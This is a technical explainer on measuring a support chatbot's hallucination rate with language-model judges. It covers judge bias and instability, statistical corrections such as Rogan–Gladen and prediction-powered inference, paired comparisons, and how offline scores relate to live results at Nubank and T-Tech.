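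In other tests, leniency has been the more common fault. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had judges check AI-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI systems that operate a computer. Two thirds of the judges' errors were accepting an unfinished task as a success, which was also the most common error for every judge. GPT-5.2 was one of the few strict judges in that test, as it was at T-Tech.

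*OSReward* suggests explicitly telling the judge to verify that the task is complete, but did not test this. The shop's sample rubric similarly includes a check that the reply explained that the delivery fee is not refundable. A judge told only to look for mistakes in general might pass a fluent reply that left this out.

Leniency matters much less when the judge compares two replies, because it has to choose between them however generous it is.

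### Wording of the instructions

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges, using two sets of instructions with the same meaning. Each judge compared a pair of answers to each of 10 questions, 20 times with each set. The majority verdict differed between the two sets in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The sample is small, and Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, for which a slight influence is enough to change the winner.

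Judges' rankings change less when the answers clearly differ. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked medical answers with five written criteria and then with none. The two rankings put pairs of answers in the same order 91.5% of the time, and the changes mostly affected answers that were already close.

Some verdicts would change even with identical instructions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) allows for this by comparing altered prompts with plain repeats. Suppose the shop rewords its rubric and 14% of verdicts change, but running the old rubric twice changes 5%. Let *b* be the share of verdicts that the new wording reverses and *r* the share that chance reverses. With a yes-or-no verdict, the result changes if one of these happens but not both:

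$$b(1-r)+(1-b)r = 0.14$$

With *r* = 0.05, this gives *b* = 0.10, so the rewording itself reversed 10% of verdicts. Before blaming a new version of the bot for a higher flag rate, the shop should check that nobody has edited the rubric in the meantime.

### Variation between identical runs

Yagubyan also had both judges repeat 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict. On the least stable question, 56% did, which was possible because judges could also declare a tie. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so some of these changes may reflect position bias rather than chance. GPT-4o-mini appeared to favour the first answer on 72% of questions, but it had written one answer in each pair, and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of this.

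These runs used the default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Setting it to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four judges repeated the same comparisons ten times at that setting, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable. Ayyagari suggests that the likely causes lie in how providers run the models, such as tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing, but didn't test them.

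These flips mostly cancelled out in the overall results of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 5% of its verdicts flipped, but when it ranked ten models, the same group of models led in all ten runs. Two less stable judges, both versions of Claude Sonnet, changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

The shop's hallucination rate would also be fairly steady. If 25 of 500 verdicts flipped at random, some in each direction, the rate would typically move by about one percentage point. A rule that every regression test must pass is much more sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each of 200 tests, the rule would block a perfect bot 87% of the time. Rerunning the judge on failed tests and taking a majority vote would help. In Yagubyan's data, three runs were enough for the majority to match the 50-run verdict about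 90% of the time, and 11 runs for 95%.

Asking a judge for the same verdict repeatedly does not reduce its bias. Norman and colleagues also measured how consistently judges repeated their verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest of the judges tested, but also had the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and had the second-largest bias. A team that checked only whether its judge gave the same verdict twice would have rated these two among the best.

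### Ties and the 21-judge study

*Reliability without Validity* reports that language-model judges matched the human verdict on MT-Bench 79–85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38–0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, 34 to 41 points depending on the judge, to chance agreement.

The treatment of ties probably explains about half of it. The percentages leave out every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. The paper doesn't say so outright, but it assumes a chance agreement of about one third, which fits three possible verdicts (first reply, second reply or tie).

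Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched people on 84.9% of the comparisons without ties and had a kappa of 0.511. If chance agreement was one third, that kappa implies an overall agreement of

$$0.333 + 0.511 \times 0.667 = 0.674$$

Including ties lowers agreement from 84.9% to 67.4%, a drop of 17.5 points. Correcting for chance accounts for the other 16.3 points. By the same calculation, ties account for 21 of GPT-4o-mini's 41 points. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, a gap of 15 points.

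A hallucination judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts has no ties, but a "cannot assess" option raises the same issue as ties. The shop should calculate percentage agreement and kappa on the same set of answers.

The study's results are also a reason to be cautious about public rankings of judges. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did consistently well across the study's benchmarks. None of those benchmarks involved checking a support reply against a customer's records.

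### Adding more judges

A panel of judges can outvote one judge's mistake if the others don't make it too. Pombal and colleagues tried a majority vote of five judges from different families. On the instruction-following test, the panel was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including accurate judges mattered more than including varied ones.

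The benefit is limited because judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51. A standard formula gives the effective number of judges, where *n* is the actual number and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors:

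$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Asking one model many times is usually worse than asking models from different families. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, panels of copies of a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, ten votes provide only as much information as 1.05 independent votes. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that varying the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. The shop would probably gain more from two or three accurate judges from different developers than from a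 large panel.

If most judges are lenient, a majority vote will be lenient too. *Beyond Consensus* got better results by letting a minority of judges reject an answer, although accuracy was still limited because the individual judges caught few invalid answers. For the shop, this rule would catch more hallucinations but also raise more false alarms.

### Rewriting the rubric automatically

At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues built five judges for a bot that answers questions about card deliveries. Each judge made one yes-or-no check. Three analysts labelled examples for each check and explained their decisions, and the majority label became the standard.

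The team then improved the judges' instructions with GEPA, an automatic prompt-writing tool. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, studied the judge's errors and the analysts' explanations and proposed changes, and the tool kept promising versions. The judge itself was GPT-4.1-mini. The paper gives accuracy for four of the checks, measured on the 30% of examples that the tool had not used:

| Check | Test examples (approx.) | Always guessing the commonest label | Handwritten instructions | Rewritten instructions |
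|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 266 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collecting the delivery address | 27 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking the delivery data | 245 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 74 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The delivery-data result is the most convincing. The judge did barely better than guessing with the handwritten instructions. It got about 37 more examples right with the rewritten ones, but was still wrong on more than a quarter of the examples.

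The address result depends on very few examples, though it looks just as impressive. The rewritten instructions got 24 of 27 right, three more than always guessing the most common label would. The paper gives a margin of error of zero for the new score only because five runs on the same 27 examples produced the same accuracy. With so few examples, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 96%. The gain in conciseness is about two answers out of 74.

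The address rubric does show what the rewriting changed. Under the original, which had about 12 lines, the judge had to check that the bot had collected the address and one extra detail. It didn't define "extra detail", and it applied even if the customer wasn't getting a new card. The judge also failed conversations in which the customer had only confirmed the address on file. The new version, about 80 lines long, has the judge first determine whether the customer needs a replacement card, whether the bank will send a physical one, and whether it is going to the same address. The judge checks how the bot collected the address only if the answers make that necessary.

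Different judge models also agreed more with each other when given the rewritten instructions. On the card-reissue check, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from zero to 0.745. Gupta and colleagues attribute the zero to GPT-4.1-mini giving every example the same label. But its reported accuracy with the handwritten instructions was 77.8%, and a judge that always gave one label could have scored only about 51%, so the starting kappa is uncertain. Other pairs of judges also agreed much more after the rewrite. All seven models in this comparison came from OpenAI, so it doesn't show that the instructions would work equally well with another developer's models.

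T-Tech used a similar method when it revised the judge that checks whether a bot addressed the customer's need. Stoianov and colleagues had an editing model read a sample of the judge's mistakes along with the human reviewers' comments, look for a recurring pattern, and rewrite part of the instructions. They then made further changes by hand.

Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.65 on the development answers and almost as much on the new ones, where it reached 0.60. Precision on the new answers also rose, from 0.61 to 0.65, so the judge hadn't improved its recall simply by flagging more answers indiscriminately. The human majority still disagreed with about a third of its flags.

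### When judges agree and are wrong

Judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, so agreement is a poor substitute for human labels, even when those are expensive. In T-Tech's tests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 flagged similar shares of the final bot's answers, 8.6% and 9.5%, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek flagged only 1.5% and 1.7%. At least one pair must be far from the true rate, and a company that had tried only that pair would not have seen the discrepancy.

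Nubank's card-reissue judge also agreed more closely with another model than with people. Its 82% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64 with the analysts, compared with 0.745 with GPT-4.1.

If a rubric contains a mistake, wording it more clearly can make judges agree on the wrong answer, because they follow the rubric more closely.

Disagreement between judges is still useful for deciding what people should read first. Pombal and colleagues found that criteria on which judges often disagreed were also more prone to self-preference, so the shop could send verdicts on those criteria to its raters. The raters would also need to read some replies that every judge had passed, because judges that all miss the same error don't disagree.

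## From judge verdicts to a hallucination rate

The share of a month's answers that the shop's judge flagged isn't the bot's true error rate, though it is the easiest figure to report. It includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out the errors the judge missed.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 answers are wrong, and its judge has a recall of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.81. (These values follow from T-Tech's human labels after the researchers' audit.) The judge flags about 42 of the 50 wrong answers and about 180 (19%) of the 950 acceptable ones. It therefore flags 22% of all answers when the true rate is 5%, and fewer than one in five of its flags are correct.

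The shop can work backwards from the flagged share if it knows the judge's recall *r* and specificity *s*. In the formula from Collot and colleagues, the flagged share is $y = rx + (1-s)(1-x)$, where *x* is the true share of wrong answers. Solving for *x* gives the corrected rate:

$$x = \frac{y+s-1}{r+s-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.222 + 0.81 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.81 − 1) = 0.032 / 0.64 = 5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. It also shows that the uncorrected flagged share is too high when the true rate is below $(1-s)/(2-r-s)$ and too low when it is above. For this judge that threshold is 53%, so at any error rate a company would tolerate, the judge makes the bot look worse than it is.

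The corrected rate is very sensitive to the specificity. If the shop believed the specificity was 0.83 instead of 0.81, the same 22.2% would give a corrected rate of 7.9%. The correction also becomes unstable as *r* + *s* approaches 1, where the judge does no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

### A hallucination rate of minus 16%

The correction can fail completely when the recall and specificity come from a different set of answers. T-Tech's judge flagged 8.6% of the final bot's answers on the company's benchmark. With the audited recall and specificity, the formula gives

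$$\frac{0.086+0.81-1}{0.83+0.81-1} = -0.16$$

This calculation, which Stoianov and colleagues don't make, combines figures from two separate parts of their study and gives an impossible answer. A judge with a specificity of 0.81 would flag 19% of a perfect bot's answers, so it could not have flagged only 8.6% of the benchmark answers. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the specificity estimate, which comes from 348 acceptable answers, has a 95% confidence interval of 76–85%, and the benchmark result requires a specificity of at least 91%.

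According to Lee and colleagues, the correction works only if the judge's recall and specificity are the same in the human-labelled sample as in the answers being measured. The share of wrong answers can differ between the two. At T-Tech, then, the high share of wrong answers in the labelled sample would not have caused the problem if the judge's specificity had been the same in both.

Specificity also depends on what the company counts as an error. The judge's 67 remaining false alarms were all harmless but unsupported additions. If the company counted these as hallucinations, the same labels would give a specificity of 1 and a recall of 0.85, and the corrected benchmark rate would be 10% instead of −16%. A rate of 10% is at least possible, but the calculation still assumes that the judge's recall was the same on the benchmark.

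Software can hide a failure like this because the confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend cuts off values below zero. A team might see a reassuring 0% instead of a negative value from which it could tell that something was wrong.

The safest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the same answers the judge is grading. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's performance can vary even within one evaluation set, and describes a version of its correction that allows for different error rates in different groups of answers. The shop might need this version if its judge graded answers about refunds well but answers about warranties badly.

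### Sampling error

Even perfect graders would get only an approximate rate from a sample. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for three possible results.

| Wrong answers found | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 5% | 2.2–11.2% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 5% | 3.8–6.5% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.2–1.2% |

Grading ten times as many answers makes the interval around 5% about a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 100 answers, the shop couldn't tell a bot that errs 3% of the time from one that errs 10%.

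If reviewers find no errors in 300 random answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the bot's error rate is about 1%. A bot with a true error rate of 1% would get through 300 answers without a mistake about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. More generally, the upper limit after *n* answers without an error is about 3/*n*. For a bot that gives 10,000 answers a month, a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong answers. The limit assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the 1% limit rises to about 1.4%.

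T-Tech's later quality review found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, with a published interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. The review was large but found only about five such errors, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice the observed rate.

These intervals treat every answer as a separate observation. If the shop runs the same 100 conversations ten times, it learns more about how much the bot's answers vary, but that isn't equivalent to running 1,000 different conversations. T-Tech's averages over three runs still describe only 500 conversations.

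### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A corrected rate has two sources of sampling error. The judge has graded a limited number of answers, and people have labelled a limited number to measure its recall and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine the two. If the judge grades *n* answers, and the human-labelled sample contains $m_w$ wrong answers and $m_a$ acceptable ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

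$$\frac{1}{r+s-1}\sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{n}+\frac{x^2\,r(1-r)}{m_w}+\frac{(1-x)^2\,s(1-s)}{m_a}}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its centre. For small samples, Lee and colleagues first add a few imaginary results to each count and shift the centre slightly.

Suppose the shop's judge grades 10,000 answers, and people label another 1,000 and find 50 wrong. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1% to 9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, even though the shop measured it on 950 answers, because the false-alarm rate applies to nearly every answer the bot gives. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten right and ten wrong answers, and then dividing the remaining labels according to which kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

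In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 accuracy levels, their corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw judge score almost never did, except at a few levels where the raw score happened to be nearly right. A second test of the method used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

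The shop's raters found 50 wrong answers in their 1,000. That count alone gives an interval of 3.8–6.5%, much narrower than 1–9%, so the shop would do better to report it and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that with unlimited judge verdicts, many human labels and a true error rate of 5%, a judge with equal recall and specificity needs about 96% on both before the corrected rate is more precise than the human count. If both are below about 85%, the human count is more precise at every error rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

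The correction is more useful the following month, when the shop has 10,000 new verdicts and no new human labels. But it then depends on the judge's recall and specificity staying the same, an assumption that failed at T-Tech.

### Prediction-powered inference

A company can also start from the human count and use the judge to refine it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose people label a random 1,000 of the shop's answers and find that 5.4% are wrong. The judge flags 23.0% of those 1,000 and 22.2% of another 10,000 that nobody has labelled. On the labelled answers it overcounts by 17.6 percentage points, so the shop subtracts 17.6 from 22.2 and gets 4.6%. In general,

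$$\text{estimate} = \text{flagged share (unlabelled)} - \big(\text{flagged share (labelled)} - \text{wrong share (labelled)}\big)$$

With this method, the shop doesn't have to calculate recall or specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any sample sizes. But the labelled answers have to be a random sample of the answers the shop wants to measure. Unlike the earlier correction, this method goes wrong if the share of wrong answers differs between the two sets.

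The judge flagged slightly more of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones (23.0% against 22.2%), which suggests that the raters got a slightly worse batch by chance, so the method lowers their 5.4% by 0.8 points. With a judge this unreliable, the difference may be mostly noise. PPI++, a refined version of the method, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. Here the best weight is about 0.16, and the estimate becomes 5.3%.

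These are the approximate margins of error for the methods at a true rate of 5%, with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 further verdicts from this judge:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 points |
| Correction using recall and specificity | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full adjustment | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±1.3 points |

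### How much human labelling a judge can save

With the best weight, the judge improves the estimate only slightly. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The proof has two steps. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, an unlimited supply of verdicts makes each human label worth at most

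$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The formula then gives at most 2.

The shop's bot is right 95% of the time, and this judge agrees with people on 81% of answers, so the limit applies. The judge's $\rho^2$ is only 0.11, so combining its verdicts with 1,000 human labels is equivalent to having about 1,130 human labels. Even judge B, which matched the raters on 95% of answers in the earlier comparison, would raise that to only about 1,590.

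A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the bot can save more human labels. If it makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the bot, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. For a bot that is right 95% of the time, a judge with 98% agreement would have $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so each human label could be worth up to five. But as the bot improves, the judge must improve too to maintain the savings.

The limit assumes that people label a plain random sample and that the estimate is right on average. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge may well be more accurate than the model if answers are much easier to check than to produce. This could apply in customer support, where the judge receives evidence that the bot had to find for itself. The shop can check by calculating the correlation from its own labels.

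In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the best possible saving was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) had a similar result. The judge's raw score was off by about 13 percentage points, and the corrected intervals were 16–20% narrower than those from human labels alone, which is equivalent to having roughly 40–55% more labels. Dividing the sample by application area worked about as well as the more elaborate method of using the judge's confidence to choose which answers to label. The shop could similarly sample refund and warranty answers separately.

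### Comparing two versions on the same conversations

A company deciding whether to replace its bot needs to know the difference between the old and new bots' error rates. It can often measure this difference more precisely than either rate. The best way is to run both bots on the same conversations and count how many only the old bot gets wrong and how many only the new bot gets wrong.

Suppose the old version gets 50 of 500 conversations wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. Those totals could arise in different ways:

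| | Many changes | Few changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 25 | 38 |
| Only the old version wrong | 25 | 12 |
| Only the new version wrong | 15 | 2 |
| Both right | 435 | 448 |
| Reduction in error rate, 95% interval | −0.5 to 4.5 points | 0.5 to 3.5 points |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the conversations where one version is right and the other is wrong, because the rest don't affect the difference. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time, so the first result is weak evidence of an improvement. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time. If the shop had tested the versions on different sets of 500 conversations, it would have seen only the totals, and the interval would have run from −1.5 to 5.5 points.

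T-Tech used a paired comparison to test whether GPT-5.5 gave better answers when it checked its own draft before replying. The share of flagged answers fell from 17.5% to 15.8%. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.6 to 3.3 points, so Stoianov and colleagues could detect a small difference with only 500 conversations. Pairing removes some of the sampling error but does not reduce the judge's bias. If the style of the revised answers made the judge less likely to flag them, that bias would account for part of the 1.7-point reduction.

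*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same principle to reduce labelling. If an old and a new model give different outputs on only 3% of inputs, their error rates can't differ by more than 3 percentage points, and establishing this takes no labels. When the models differ more often, people label only a sample of the inputs where they differ. In tests on models that sort inputs into categories, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Where labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random.

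Its guarantees don't extend to open-ended answers graded by a judge. Two support bots will rarely write identical replies, so the shop can't tell whether the replies agree without grading them. The shop could have people read the conversations where the judge's verdicts on the two replies differ, but they would also need to read a sample of the rest, because the judge might have passed both replies when one was wrong.

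### Sharing one human-labelled sample between two bots

Since human labels are expensive, the shop might label only the old bot's answers, measure the judge's recall and specificity on those, and use them to correct both bots' rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this is risky. When both corrections use the same recall and specificity, most of the formula cancels out:

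$$x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}} = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r+s-1}$$

The denominator is between 0 and 1 if the judge is better than chance but imperfect, so the correction enlarges the difference between the flagged shares without changing its direction. If the judge's verdicts put the bots in the wrong order, the corrected figures will be in the same wrong order, with a larger gap between them.

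In the earlier example of a false improvement, the judge flagged 9% of the old bot's answers and 6% of the new bot's, although both bots gave wrong answers 10% of the time. Correcting both shares with the old bot's recall of 90% gives 10% and 6.7%, so the false improvement grows from 3 points to 3.3.

With a weaker judge the damage is much greater. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These were the estimates of its lead:

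| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's labels only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction based on Qwen's labels counted Gemma's wrongly rejected answers as real errors and then magnified the gap between the models. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, and it used no more labels in total than the shared correction, but it overstated Gemma's lead and its interval did not contain the true value.

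Fiedler recommends calculating *r* + *s* − 1 separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. In biology, the values were 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, far enough apart to make a shared correction clearly suspect. But a shared correction can mislead even when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two models' values could have been due to chance, and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

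The shop should therefore have people label answers from both versions of its bot. If both versions reply to the same conversations, the shop can also make a paired comparison.

### Combining complaints with a random sample

These methods all estimate an overall rate, which the shop can't calculate from its complaint file. The shop can use the file to measure the share of known failures that a new version fixes, which was 37 of 44, or 84%, in the earlier example. That figure has no sampling error because the shop tested every case, though another run might give a slightly different result and the judge might have made mistakes. If the shop wants to predict how the version would do on similar complaints in future, it should treat the 44 cases as a sample, which gives an interval of 71–92%.

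A random sample is necessary to estimate the error rate among all answers, the error rate for each topic, and the number of new errors that a version introduces.

The shop can combine the two sources if it knows how likely it was to check each answer. It weights each checked answer by one divided by that probability, so an answer with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) uses it for AI tests.

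In the same example, the bot gave 10,000 answers, and customers reported 44 of the 300 wrong ones. Suppose staff check all 44 reports and a random 1,000 of the other 9,956 answers, where they find 26 errors. Each reported error counts once, because staff were certain to check it. Each of the 26 counts 9.956 times, for a total of about 259. The estimate is therefore 303 wrong answers, or 3.0%, close to the true 300. The shop doesn't need to know what share of errors customers report, because it set each answer's chance of being checked. But the complaints hardly make the estimate more precise, since most of the wrong answers were unreported.

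Sampling more heavily from the answers that the judge flagged helps more. Suppose the judge flags 800 of 10,000 answers, and people read 200 from each group:

| Group | Answers | Read by people | Found wrong | Each counts as | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 200 | 2 | 46 | 92 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 102 | | 492 |

The estimate is 4.9%. Without the weights, the shop would have reported 102 out of 400, or 25.5%. The margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 400 answers chosen at random. But the estimate depends on the two errors found among the unflagged answers, and a third error there would have raised it by almost half a point.

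Weighting can't make up for answers that had no chance of being selected. No set of weights could turn T-Tech's 8.6% into a rate for all the bank's customers, because the benchmark contains none of the conversations that the old bot closed by itself.

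## Whether test results predict what happens to customers

Tests on stored conversations, usually called offline tests, involve no customers. A bot can do well on them and still perform worse than expected when it goes live, so companies tend to release new versions in stages.

### Four stages of a release

The shop would first run the new version on its regression set, which includes Marta's case. This reveals old errors that have returned, but not errors that nobody has reported yet.

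To find those, the shop runs the new version on a random sample of recent conversations and limits the share of answers its judge may flag. The current version's share, measured with the same judge and conversations, is a safer limit than a fixed percentage because the share varies so much between judges. T-Tech had no fixed limit at this stage. Stoianov and colleagues weighed several offline measures together, then had specialists read each leading candidate's responses to 20 conversations and look for erratic or harmful behaviour.

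The next stage is a small live trial. A stored conversation can't show whether the customer accepts the new reply, argues with it or asks for an operator, or whether the company's systems respond in time. Nubank first gives new versions 1–5% of traffic, according to Gupta and colleagues, and watches customer satisfaction, transfers to operators and error rates. A trial this small will reveal a broken tool but not a modest rise in hallucinations. If a new version wrote 1% of the shop's 10,000 monthly answers and got 3% of them wrong, it would make about three mistakes a month.

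Finally, people read a random sample of live conversations alongside the customers' records. This is the only stage at which reviewers can find a false statement that the judge passed and the customer believed. T-Tech required that fewer than 5% of the conversation segments its reviewers read contain critical errors.

### T-Tech's live trials

T-Tech ran two live trials of its referral bot. The first lasted nine days and randomly assigned 19,118 customers to the old scripted bot, a bot running on GPT-5.5, or one of three versions of the company's own model. The second lasted eight days and compared the winner with the old bot, using about 17,500 conversations for each.

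| Eight-day trial | Old bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

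The share of conversations closed without an operator rose by 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 18.8), so the new bot clearly saved the company work. But this trial provides little evidence about whether hallucination tests predict live results, because the old bot sent prewritten text and the company had replaced the knowledge base, the tools and the model at once.

Even the fall in errors that reviewers found mostly involved errors other than false statements. The largest change was in actions unrelated to the customer's needs, which fell from 17.1% of conversations to 1.5%. The other published categories are irrelevant advice, irrelevant or unnecessary questions, and failure to respond to an upset customer. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, which could be chance.

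### The judge's flags and the reviewers' findings

The nine-day trial is a better test of whether offline grades predict what happens to customers, because it included several bots that the offline judge had already graded. Reviewers read 800 conversations from each of T-Tech's own three versions without knowing which version wrote the replies. For the final bot and the version trained to imitate GPT-5.5, Stoianov and colleagues also report how many answers made factual claims that the bot's evidence didn't support.

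| | Imitates GPT-5.5 | Final bot |
|---|---|---|
| Offline: judge flagged the answer | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Offline: judge flagged outside knowledge | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Live: reviewers found an unsupported claim | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Live: reviewers found a critical error | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The judge and the reviewers both found fewer problems with the final bot than with the imitating version. The judge flagged the imitating version 1.6 times as often, while the reviewers found unsupported claims in it roughly eight times as often. Anyone relying on the offline totals would have expected a much smaller improvement than the reviewers found.

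Part of the difference comes from the judge's broader definition of an error and the benchmark's harder conversations. The flags for outside knowledge are much closer to the reviewers' figures. That closeness may be partly luck, because a distorted amount or deadline should also count as an unsupported claim, and the judge flagged distortions in 10.2% and 8.0% of answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which T-Tech tried offline as judges, were more lenient than GPT-5.5 and also came closer to the reviewers. Two bots are too few to show which measure predicts best, and the reviewers' 0.6% probably rests on only about five answers.

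The third version's results suggest that even the ranking of versions by test score may not predict their ranking with customers. This version was rewarded in training for imitating human operators, and the judge flagged 23.5% of its answers, compared with 13.6% for the version that imitated GPT-5.5. But reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of the third version's conversations and 3.1% of the other's, a difference that chance could easily explain.

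### The version that imitated operators

T-Tech built this third version because accuracy alone doesn't make a reply helpful, and helpfulness is hard to measure. Its researchers reasoned that experienced operators know how to present an answer. They sorted conversations into 15 types and wrote a template for each, with an ideal reply and the expected order of its parts. In training, they rewarded the bot for following the templates' structure, level of detail and tone, as well as for accuracy and for addressing the customer's need.

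To test whether the training had worked, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare this version's replies with the final bot's, using the template as a guide. It chose the operator-like replies in 74.2% of 415 votes, excluding ties. The researchers had also compared GPT-5.5's choices with the majority choice of three human raters on 1,500 pairs of answers, and the agreement (kappa) was 0.63.

With real customers, however, the operator-like version did worse than the final bot. It closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the final bot, and reduced operators' time per customer by 11.0%, compared with 28.6%. The human ratings had shown that the judge could often pick the answer people preferred, but not that those preferences predicted whether a customer would still need an operator.

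The hallucination judge would have chosen correctly between these two versions. But none of T-Tech's main offline measures puts all four language-model bots in the right order:

| Version | Answers flagged | Need addressed | Conversations answered | Closed without an operator (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% | 85.2% |
| Final bot | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
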